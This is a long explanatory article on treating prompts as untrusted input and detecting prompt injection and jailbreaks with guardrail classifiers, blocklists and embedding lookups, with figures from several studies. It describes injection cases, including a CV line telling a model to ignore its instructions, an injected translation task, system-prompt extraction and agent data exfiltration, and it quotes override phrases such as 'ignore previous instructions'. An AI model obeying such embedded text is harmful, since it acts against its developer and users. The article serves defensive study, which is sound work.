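# Treating prompts as untrusted input: detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks with classifiers and topic moderation

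## Why a prompt is untrusted input

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Developers use these models to build applications such as customer-service chatbots and assistants that read email. They write instructions in ordinary language and add the text the task needs, such as a user's question, a web page, a file, or the output of another program. People outside the developer's control write most of this added text, and any of it may contain its own instructions. Security engineers call text untrusted input when it comes from a source the application has no reason to obey.

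Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid. Developers defend against both with filters that inspect text entering or leaving the model and can flag or block it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiting application that tells a model to score whether a CV meets an employer's requirements, then appends each candidate's CV. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated text it was supposed to assess as a command. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system, and a recruiter who opens the CV may see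 nothing unusual. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker places the instructions in material the model reads, rather than typing them into the application as in direct prompt injection.

### One sequence of tokens

The application in this example joins the recruiter's instructions and the CV into one string, so the model does not receive them separately. A program called a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model's input is that list of numbers. A typical model uses the list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the list, and runs the computation again until the reply is complete.

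Chat applications do add some structure to the string. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes special tokens, which are reserved vocabulary entries that carry no ordinary meaning and mark structure, such as the start and end of the sequence or the beginning of a user's or assistant's turn. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the full input strings used in its experiments with two families of models. For one family, the tokenizer's template produced a marker for the start of the text, a header naming the user, the user's message, a marker for the end of the turn, and a header naming the assistant, followed by space for the reply. For the other family, the template also inserted a system message, the slot that developers use for their own instructions, with a stock sentence describing the model as a helpful assistant.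 In both cases, the model received the markers and the user's words in a single sequence. Web pages and search results enter the sequence in the same way, usually under a marker for tool output.

Developers train models to rank these roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that system instructions are supposed to outrank the user's messages, and that the model is supposed to treat tool output as information, not as instructions. But no separate mechanism enforces this ranking. A role marker is another token in the list, and its influence on the tokens around it depends on what the model learnt in training.

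To measure how much influence the markers have, the three researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles. They then trained a small classifier, called a role probe, to predict the role from the model's internal numbers. Because the wording was the same under every marker, the probe could learn only the markers' effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probe gave one role's passages an average probability of 85% of belonging to that role. The average was 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers. In another test, the style of the text had far more effect than its label. Text written like a user's message but labelled as tool output registered in one model as 88% user and 9% tool.

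In this work, the model's behaviour followed these internal measurements. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can act through tools) send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. Rewording one kind of attack to remove its imitated style but keep its argument cut its success rate from 61% to 10%, which suggests that the style was a cause of the attack's success.

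Even without a firm boundary, not every injection succeeds. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injections in a web page, 0 to 2% succeeded against most of the models they tested, and 26% succeeded against one model. They attribute the resistance to the models refusing text that resembled attacks memorized in training, without recognizing that it came from a web page. If they are right, a model's resistance to known injections does not reliably predict its resistance to injections with new wording.

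### What filters have to catch

Developers use filters against several kinds of text, which differ in the writer's intent and in whether the wording reveals it.

| Kind | What the writer wants | Subject of the text | Trick in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Content that safety rules forbid | Harmful | None |
| Jailbreak | The same content, in spite of the rules | Harmful, though the wording may disguise it | Wording designed to defeat the rules |
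| Prompt injection, direct or indirect | Control over what the application does | Anything, and often harmless | An instruction from someone without the authority to give it |
| Extraction | The application's hidden instructions | Usually harmless | Sometimes an injection, sometimes a plain question |

Someone who asks outright how to make a dangerous drug is making a harmful request without using a trick. Ye and colleagues tested a standard set of 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. The plain requests succeeded 0 to 4% of the time, and familiar jailbreaks did no better. With a new kind of jailbreak attached, the same requests succeeded more than 80% of the time against three of the models and between 17% and 52% of the time against the other three. A filter that looks only for trickery would have passed all the plain requests and left the model to refuse them. A filter that looks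 only at subject matter gets no extra evidence when a jailbreak is added, because the subject stays the same.

A prompt injection need not mention a harmful subject. In the example that made the attack widely known, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to translate a text from English to French. The text contained an instruction to write a silly boast instead, and GPT-3 wrote the boast. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reports that it did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to mislead. A list of harmful subjects would not include bad translations or requests to invite someone to a job interview. Such text is an attack because it comes from the wrong party, and a filter that sees only the words may be unable to tell where they came from.

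Extraction can look even more innocent. In September 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists more serious cases, including the exposure of the hidden instructions behind Microsoft's New Bing search engine and the theft of secrets through GitHub's Copilot programming assistant.

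Writers on the subject use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry in an earlier risk list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing and counted the disclosure of a system prompt as an instance. Willison (2024) objected to people saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He defines injection as an attack on an application that works by joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself. Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces these definitions. Blue41's *Prompt Injection 101* instead describes jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and injection as a method that can serve that goal or others, such as phishing or data theft. A filter's detection rate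 for "prompt injection" therefore means little unless one knows which of these things its testers counted.

### A name borrowed from databases

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* records that the company found the flaw while using a GPT-3 model for classification and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before the attack had a name. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, and called it a "prompt-injection attack". Willison proposed the same name on 12 September, the day after Goodside published the translation examples, and it came into common use. Willison (2025) has since credited @himbodhisattva with coining it.

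Most programs send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. SQL injection, an attack from the late 1990s, lets a visitor add commands of their own. For example, a programmer might write a query that looks up a user by name, leaving a gap between two quotation marks for whatever the visitor types. The program inserts the visitor's text into the gap and sends the whole string to the database. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command to delete the table of users, the database reads that quotation mark as the end of the name, runs the rest as SQL and deletes the table.

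The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder for the name and sends the visitor's text separately. This fixes the structure of the command, so the database treats the visitor's text only as a value. If someone types the deleting command, the database looks for a user with that name and finds none. The programmer does not have to foresee the attack or recognise it.

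An application built on a language model also joins trusted and untrusted strings. A database has a grammar that determines whether a quotation mark closes a name, so an attacker has to use certain characters to escape from the slot. A language model has no such grammar, so a sentence in a CV can take effect as an instruction without any special characters, and there is no stage of processing at which a placeholder could keep it separate.

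Early attempts were made to separate instructions from data in prompts. Willison wanted an interface with one input for each, and learnt that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields. Injections placed in the data field still worked, so separating the inputs in the interface had not separated them inside the model. Goodside then tried presenting the text to translate as a quoted string in a fixed format. This was closer to escaping, an older database practice in which the program marks special characters so that they lose their special meaning. Another user, Brian Mastenbrook, found an injection that appeared to get past the quotation. Within the week, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection", just after saying that he did know how to beat SQL injection. A note added to the first post in April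 2023 describes a parameterised prompt as extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that, according to OWASP's latest guidance, there is still no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

### The inherently confusable deputy

David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection has become dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same kind of fix. In a database, the engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in queries. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He sees training a model to prioritize instructions, marking off the data in a prompt, and detecting injections as attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead.

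The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, an American company that sold time on shared computers, which Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the system's managers had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the debugging output replace the billing records.

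Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the managers who installed it, with no way to state which one it was using for a given file. He finds the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could refuse file names in its own directory, but some user might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse only the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen logical operators.

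His remedy is the capability, an object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The managers give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for the debugging output. A user who has no right to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler, so the trick fails without anyone inspecting a file name.

Capabilities can therefore solve the classical confused deputy problem, but they depend on a program that keeps one party's authority separate from another party's text. Hardy's compiler could do that because one piece of its code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output. A language model that reads mail on someone's behalf also acts with one party's authority on another party's text, but it processes the developer's instruction and the stranger's email in the same computation. This is why David C calls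 language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that the risk will remain whatever product a company buys. He advises developers to limit the harm a fooled model can do, and adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

He says it is "very possible", and that there is "a good chance", that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection as they have SQL injection. His argument rests on how current models work, which does not prove that later ones must work the same way. Better training might yet teach models to tell reliably where each passage came from, and Ye and colleagues hold that this ability would protect against attacks a model had never met. But training promises less than a parameterised query, which blocks SQL injection whatever the attacker types. Training makes failures rarer, and an attacker who can easily try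 again has every reason to look for those that remain.

David C also expects a wave of prompt injection attacks, similar to the earlier wave of SQL injection, if companies put language models into most of their software without designing for injection. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on databases and few had taken precautions. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that period.

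### First in the rankings, scarce in the records

Practitioners share this worry. Prompt injection ranks first in the current edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026), published on 3 August 2026, as it did in the 2023 and 2025 editions. Disclosure of sensitive information is second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires, has risen from sixth to third. Extraction of hidden instructions is eighth, under the new name "hidden context exposure", which also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and anything else the application puts in the prompt out of the user's sight. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's advice to assume that outsiders can discover all of this and to treat none of it as secret.

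The new edition is the first to check practitioners' opinions against recorded incidents. According to Respan, the foundation collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, classified the 6,639 with enough detail, and based a quarter of the ranking on them and three quarters on a vote of practitioners. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports the foundation's explanation that companies defend so hard against injection that few clean cases reach a public database.

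That may well be true, but we can't confirm it from the count. There would also be few recorded incidents if attackers had so far found little to gain, or if injections were recorded only as the leaks or deletions they caused. Prompt injection's first place on the list is mainly evidence of what defenders of these systems fear.

### Lists of blocked phrases

The simplest filter searches incoming text for phrases that attackers have used before. Security Arsenal (2026), a security company, published an experimental rule of this type for web server logs. It raises an alert when a request contains any of six strings, including "ignore previous instructions", "developer mode" and "translate the following". Many people begin ordinary translation requests with the third phrase. In Goodside's example, it was part of the legitimate instruction, and the injection came after it. The company's notes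 list fiction, role-play and developers' testing as sources of false alarms. The rule also checks only the query part of a web address, so it would miss a line hidden in an uploaded CV or in a page that the model fetched.

Lists of this kind miss attacks for a more basic reason, which David C warns about: an attacker has infinitely many ways to rephrase. The model responds to a sentence's meaning, but the filter compares only characters, so the same demand can get through in different vocabulary, another tone or another language. Adding each new wording to the list as it appears repeats the work that Hardy foresaw for the compiler and its sensitive files. In ordinary web security, developers often do better to specify what is acceptable and reject everything else. That works for a date or an email address, but it helps little with a CV or a customer's complaint, where the application has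 to accept free prose and nobody can write down in advance every form that honest prose may take. Classifiers score a text by its resemblance to earlier attacks, so they can catch some of the rewordings that an exact search misses.

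## Where a filter sits and how its score becomes a decision

A filter can score only the text it receives, so its place in the application limits what it can catch. Suppose a company connects an assistant to its documents and email. An employee asks the assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice, check it against the company's payment rules and reply to the supplier. The application sends the model the employee's message and passages from the payment rules. The model requests a search of the mailbox, receives the supplier's email, writes a reply for the email program to send, and gives the employee a summary. Developers can put a filter at each of these steps.

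### One request, several checks

The first check reads the employee's message. It can catch a jailbreak or a direct injection that the employee types, but not an injection in the supplier's email, which the application has not yet fetched. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for agent developers, describes two ways to run this check. In blocking mode, the model waits for the result. In parallel mode, the model starts at once, which saves time but may waste work on a request that the check then rejects.

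The second check reads the passages retrieved from the payment rules. According to *Guardrails Process*, in the documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, a filter here can reject a single passage or alter it, for example by masking personal data. The model then works from whatever remains.

Before a tool call, a filter can read the proposed action, including the recipient and text of the reply. After the call, it can read what the tool returned. Here that is the supplier's email, the most likely place for an indirect prompt injection. Microsoft offers both checks for agents on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, alongside checks on the user's input and the final output. Foundry's filter for prompt attacks, Prompt Shields, checks only the user's input for attacks by the user. Microsoft's scan for instructions hidden in other people's documents covers both the user's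 input and tool responses, but the developer has to select those points. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, checks on input and output are the most common kinds. An application with only those two would pass the supplier's email to the model unfiltered.

The last filter checks the model's answer. It can catch forbidden content regardless of the prompt that produced it, but it runs too late to stop actions the model took before answering. If an injection has already made the assistant forward an invoice to a stranger, blocking the answer does not undo that.

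An answer may also look harmless when a filter reads it without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) replaced separate filters for prompts and answers with a single filter that reads the answer together with its prompt while the model is still writing. People hired to defeat the filters found 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the new filter. The new filter's rate was about half the old one, though two cases are too few to establish the size of the improvement. It cost about 50% more to run.

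Applications with several agents can have gaps between checks. In OpenAI's toolkit, the input check runs only for the first agent in a chain, so if the assistant hands the mailbox search to a second agent, the check does not cover what that agent receives. The output check runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool checks belong to individual tools and run at every call. Foundry can leave a different gap, because an agent's set of checks completely replaces the set on its underlying model. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose set covers violent content in input and output but not in tool traffic. Foundry then does not scan the tool traffic for violence, even if the model's set includes that check.

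### Block, ask or log

The developer also decides what the application does when a filter flags a text. It can block a user's message, which usually means a refusal. For a tool result, it can drop the text or stop the task and ask a person. If the result was harmless, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, counts the task as lost either way, since the agent cannot finish it without the result.

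Asking a person for approval first suits actions that are hard to undo. In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can mark a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval regardless of any filter's score. When the model calls the tool, the program doesn't carry out the action but records it and saves the state of the run. A person or an automatic policy then approves or rejects the action, and the run resumes from the same point. For sensitive security work, OpenAI advises developers to refuse the action if the review times out.

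The mildest response is to record the flag and let the text through. Foundry calls this "annotate", and its results show whether the filter only detected an attack or also blocked it. Microsoft recommends switching to this mode when false alarms are a problem, but its overview says that only models can use it and that agents must use blocking. Before turning on blocking, an operator can also use the logs to count how often a new filter would have interrupted people.

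### Score, threshold and rates

Most of these filters contain a classifier that gives each text a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for texts that look more like attacks. The filter flags any text that scores at or above a threshold. Many classifiers come with a threshold of 0.5, but a score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean the text has an even chance of being an attack. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually lets more attacks through.

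Some products offer named levels instead of a number, and the names can be misleading. For harmful content, Microsoft's Low setting flags everything of low severity and above, while High flags only the most severe content. But Microsoft's documentation calls Low the "least restrictive" setting.

Three measures describe the results at a given threshold:

- The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags. Researchers also call it recall or the true-positive rate.
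- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks.

Precision depends on how common attacks are. If *p* is the share of texts that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its filter detects 90% of the attacks. The filter catches 900 and misses 100. The other 999,000 prompts are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

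| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | about 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | about 90% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, a reviewer who spent one minute on each flag would need about 180 hours, nearly all of it on harmless prompts. At 0.1%, reviewing the flags would take about 32 hours. The table assumes 90% detection throughout, which is optimistic because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms normally means missing more attacks.

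Many published tests use similar numbers of attacks and harmless texts, which hides this problem. On 1,000 of each, a filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 900 attacks and wrongly flag 10 harmless texts. Its precision would be about 99%, compared with 8% in the application above.

The more texts an agent reads for one task, the more likely a false alarm is to interrupt it. If a filter has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, an agent reading 20 harmless tool results has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Liu measured this by running the correct tool calls for 97 simulated tasks with no attacks present. One widely used classifier flagged 30% of the 339 tool results, enough to stop 69% of the tasks.

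### How a high AUC can hide a poor filter

Each threshold gives one false-positive rate and one detection rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for all thresholds, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

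Researchers like AUC because it lets them compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. But AUC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and an operator can tolerate only the lowest of these. The range below a 1% false-positive rate contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC.

A filter that scores 2% of harmless texts above every attack and the other 98% below every attack has an AUC of 0.98. But if the operator allows a false-positive rate of only 1%, the threshold must be above every attack's score, so the filter catches no attacks. A second filter that scores 80% of attacks above every harmless text, but cannot tell the other 20% from harmless texts, has an AUC of only 0.90. Yet it can catch 80% of attacks with no false positives.

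AUC and detection at a low false-positive rate can also move in opposite directions when a developer changes a real classifier. Liu gave one classifier the user's request as well as the tool result. Its AUC on a benchmark of simulated agent tasks rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 20% to 9%, so a developer looking only at AUC would have mistaken the change for an improvement. The classifier's documentation did not describe this use, and Liu suggests that the extra input may have been unlike its training data.

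### PromptShield and very low false-positive rates

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, January 2025) judges injection filters mainly by how well they detect attacks at very low false-positive rates. It considers two kinds of user. An application's developer needs to filter only that application's prompts, while a company that provides a model may want to filter all its traffic, much of which is ordinary chat. The paper treats chat as free of prompt injection, because a person typing directly to a model has no developer's instructions to subvert. A provider's filter must therefore avoid flagging an enormous volume of chat.

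Their benchmark combines chat with application prompts that contain an instruction and some data. They made most of the attacks by using several standard templates to add a second task to the data, and took others from a public hacking competition and an existing collection. The training and test portions draw on different datasets and use different wordings to introduce the second task. The researchers trained classifiers on 20,000 texts and tested them on about 24,000. For each classifier, they looked for thresholds that gave false-positive rates close to 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%.

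Test results for PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, show how much the threshold matters. At the default of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.9% of the harmless texts. Reducing false positives to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, which lowered detection to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% detection at a 1% false-positive rate in its own evaluation.

The best PromptShield classifier, built on a Llama language model with 8 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.998. It caught 94.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. In the application with a million prompts, the 0.1% setting would catch 653 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so about 40% of the flags would be right. At the 0.05% setting, about 49% of the flags would be right, but the classifier would miss more than half the attacks.

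A higher AUC did not always mean that a classifier caught more attacks at a given false positive rate. One smaller version, built on DeBERTa, a compact model often used to classify text, had an AUC of 0.976 and caught 43% of attacks at 1% false positives. Another, built on Google's FLAN-T5-base, had a lower AUC of 0.971 but caught 71%. Among the older classifiers, PromptGuard had the highest AUC, at 0.874, but InjecGuard, at 0.765, caught more attacks at three of the four false positive limits.

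A threshold chosen for one kind of traffic may also fail on another. The researchers trained a version without chat data and set its threshold to give 0.05% false positives on application prompts, but the same threshold gave 0.32% on chat. Including chat in the training data lowered the chat rate to 0.06% but also reduced detection on application prompts from 71% to 54%. A developer protecting a single application might therefore prefer the version trained without chat, while a provider could hardly use it.

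These detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same texts they used to measure detection, and they say they should have used separate validation data. The strictest limit, 0.05%, also rests on very few examples, because even if all 24,000 test texts had been harmless, 0.05% of them would be only 12. The tests also did not include attackers who adapt to the filter, conversations with several turns, or tool calls.

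An operator has to set the threshold before new traffic arrives. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated earlier versions of their filter to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then ran the final version in a shadow deployment, where it scored live conversations without affecting them. It flagged 0.05% of them, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% reported for the previous generation. Some of those flags may have been real attacks, so the share of conversations wrongly flagged was at most 0.05%.

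### The Nottingham study

A filter that leads in one test may fall behind when the false-positive limit or the data changes. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, University of Nottingham, May 2026) examined this by comparing 16 classifiers and combinations of classifiers. The simplest gave weights to words and two-word phrases. Others used embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. Two more were trained versions of DeBERTa and a similar model, RoBERTa. The researchers also wrote rules that add points when a prompt tries to override earlier instructions, imitates a system message or assigns the model a new role, and they combined these rules with the other methods.

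Akinrele and Gowda trained the classifiers on 694 prompts from three public collections and tested them on four sets of prompts. The first contained 149 unseen prompts from the same collections. The second mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions, 384 of each. The third contained 339 injections and 339 harmless prompts written to include words typical of attacks. The last was a larger injection benchmark with 1,993 attacks and as many harmless prompts. They repeated the training on three samples and averaged the results.

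They reported detection at false-positive limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, along with macro-F1. The F1 score combines precision and recall in a single number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the attack and harmless classes. In all four settings, the detector with the highest macro-F1 was not the one that caught the most attacks at the 1% limit.

| Test setting | Best macro-F1 | Highest detection at 1% false positives |
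|---|---|---|
| Unseen prompts from the training collections | RoBERTa, with or without rules (0.95) | DeBERTa (74%) |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa (0.75) | RoBERTa with rules (46%) |
| Injections and harmless prompts with attack-like words | Word weights (0.81) | DeBERTa (35%) |
| Larger injection benchmark | Embeddings with rules (0.73) | RoBERTa with rules (12%) |

Changing the limit could also reverse the order. In the third setting, DeBERTa beat the word weights by 35% to 23% at the 1% limit, but the word weights led by 75% to 64% at the 10% limit. DeBERTa's results there varied greatly with the training sample, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points at the 1% limit and 38 at the 10% limit, so its lead at the 1% limit is uncertain. The first setting contained only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm is already 2.5% and a 1% limit allows none.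 DeBERTa's 74% therefore depends on whichever harmless prompt scored highest in each sample.

Akinrele and Gowda attribute the changes in ranking to the evidence available in each setting. They think the attacks in the third setting contain telltale words that a simple classifier can pick out, while the second setting requires a better grasp of meaning. The definition of an attack also changes, from harmful requests in the second setting to injections in the third and fourth.

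Adding suspicious phrases by hand did not reliably help. In the third setting, a short list of them cut the word-weight classifier's detection rate from 23% to 1% at the 1% limit, probably because the harmless prompts contained the same phrases. Results for LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf filter, varied just as sharply. It beat the Nottingham classifiers shown beside it on the larger injection benchmark at the 1% and 5% limits, but caught nothing in the third setting at the 1% limit.

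One combination of classifiers had an AUC of 0.91 on the unseen prompts from the training collections but caught no attacks at the 1% false-positive limit. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that such failures may be due to poor calibration, which means that the scores do not match real probabilities. They did not test this, and it is an unlikely explanation because they read the detection rates from the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. A standard correction such as temperature scaling, which makes a classifier's scores more or less extreme, leaves that order unchanged and so cannot raise the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. It might help an operator choose a threshold in advance, but a classifier that ranks a few harmless prompts above most attacks needs better training or better evidence.

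## Classifiers that compare prompts as vectors

An embedding model lets a filter compare texts by something closer to meaning than the characters that a list of blocked phrases matches. It turns each text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. Such a list is called a vector and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

Most embedding models are related to the language models they help protect. An embedding model splits the text into tokens, gives each one a starting vector, and adjusts that vector several times based on the surrounding tokens. The word "bank" therefore gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". Many models then average the token vectors to get a single vector for the whole text.

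Developers train the embedding model on pairs of related texts so that the texts in each pair get similar vectors. The choice of pairs determines what "similar" means. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) note in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* that some models place texts near others like them, while others place questions near their answers. Neither kind of training is about attacks, so a filter that uses such a model relies on attacks happening to lie near one another.

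Developers build two kinds of filter on these vectors. A lookup filter stores the vectors of known attacks and flags any new text whose vector is close to one of them. A trained classifier learns from vectors that people have labelled as attacks or harmless texts, and does not need the examples after training.

### Cosine similarity and a toy lookup

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors **a** and **b** with *n* numbers each, it is

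cos(**a**, **b**) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

where |**a**| is the length of the arrow, √(*a*₁² + … + *a*ₙ²). The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose a model produced only three numbers per text, and a filter stored one attack as (0.8, 0.6, 0), with a similarity threshold of 0.9. All the vectors here have a length of about 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is about the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For a reworded attack at (0.6, 0.8, 0), this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, which is above the threshold.

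| New text | Vector | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded attack | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | Flagged, correctly |
| Harmless question that quotes an attack | (0.8, 0.5, 0.33) | about 0.94 | Flagged, wrongly |
| Request for a recipe | (0, 0.1, 0.995) | 0.06 | Passed, correctly |

The question might come from an employee who pastes a suspicious line from an email and asks what it means. Most of the question's words are the attacker's, so its vector points in almost the same direction as the attack's. A threshold of 0.95 would let the question through and still catch this attack, but it would miss an attack reworded slightly more, with a similarity of 0.91.

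### Looking up known attacks

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that widely used defence tools combine lookup with hand-written patterns and trained text classifiers. According to *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the developer collects attacks from public repositories, research datasets and testing exercises, embeds them, and stores the vectors with labels. The filter embeds each incoming prompt with the same model and compares it with the stored vectors. The developer tunes the threshold and keeps adding new attacks without retraining anything.

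In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested this design without any other filter. They started with 15,237 English prompts labeled unsafe in a public collection, removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept those that at least one of two other safety classifiers also classified as unsafe. The remaining 13,811 prompts were the stored attacks. A prompt's score was its highest similarity to any of them. They tested the filter on four collections, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, allowing at most 1% false positives.

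| Test collection | Caught in English | Caught in translation |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the collection that supplied the store | 25.6% | 20–23% |
| Another collection of prompt injections | 91.9% | 79–88% |
| JailbreakBench, a varied set of harmful requests | 23.0% | 14–21% |
| Aegis, a broad content-safety collection | 3.3% | 5–6% |

Lookup works well on the attacks in the second row, which follow familiar templates. The filter caught most of them even when they were in Arabic and the stored attacks were in English. The last two collections include many unsafe requests that follow no template and so may not resemble any stored attack, and the filter was almost useless on Aegis.

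The first row is more surprising, since the stored attacks and the test prompts came from the same source. The problem seems to be that this collection's harmless prompts also lie close to the attacks. At a much looser threshold, Alanova and colleagues caught 98% of its English attacks but also flagged 80% of its harmless prompts. With only a quarter of the stored attacks, they caught 95% of the attacks and flagged 63% of the harmless prompts.

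This growth occurs because a prompt's score is its highest similarity to any entry. A new entry can raise that score but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold, adding entries can't lower the detection rate or the false-positive rate. An operator who adds attacks every week has to keep checking the threshold against harmless traffic. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model. Alanova and colleagues settled on 0.66 for theirs, well below the 0.9 in the toy example.

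### Training a classifier on labelled vectors

A trained classifier can learn from examples which numbers in the vector help to tell attacks from harmless texts, while a lookup gives every number a fixed role whether or not it helps.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

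score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ + *b*)).

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until labelled attacks score high and labelled harmless texts score low. In the toy example, the third number separates the employee's question from the attacks. Given enough labelled questions like it, training might produce weights of 2, 2 and −6 and a constant of −1.5. The reworded attack then scores 0.79, the question 0.29 and the recipe less than 0.001, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies all three correctly.

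A random forest can draw a more complicated boundary through the space than logistic regression, which can draw only a single flat one. It consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the 40th number is above 0.02. Every tree trains on a random sample of the examples and considers random subsets of the numbers, so the trees make different mistakes, and the forest combines their votes. XGBoost, another common method, builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

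### Ayub and Majumdar's early test

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (October 2024), Ayub and Majumdar described their work as the first to test such classifiers on malicious prompts. They gathered six public collections and removed duplicates, which left 467,057 prompts, 24% of them malicious. They trained on 80% of the prompts and tested on the rest. They used three embedding models: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces 1,536 numbers per text, and two open models, gte-large (1,024) and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (384).

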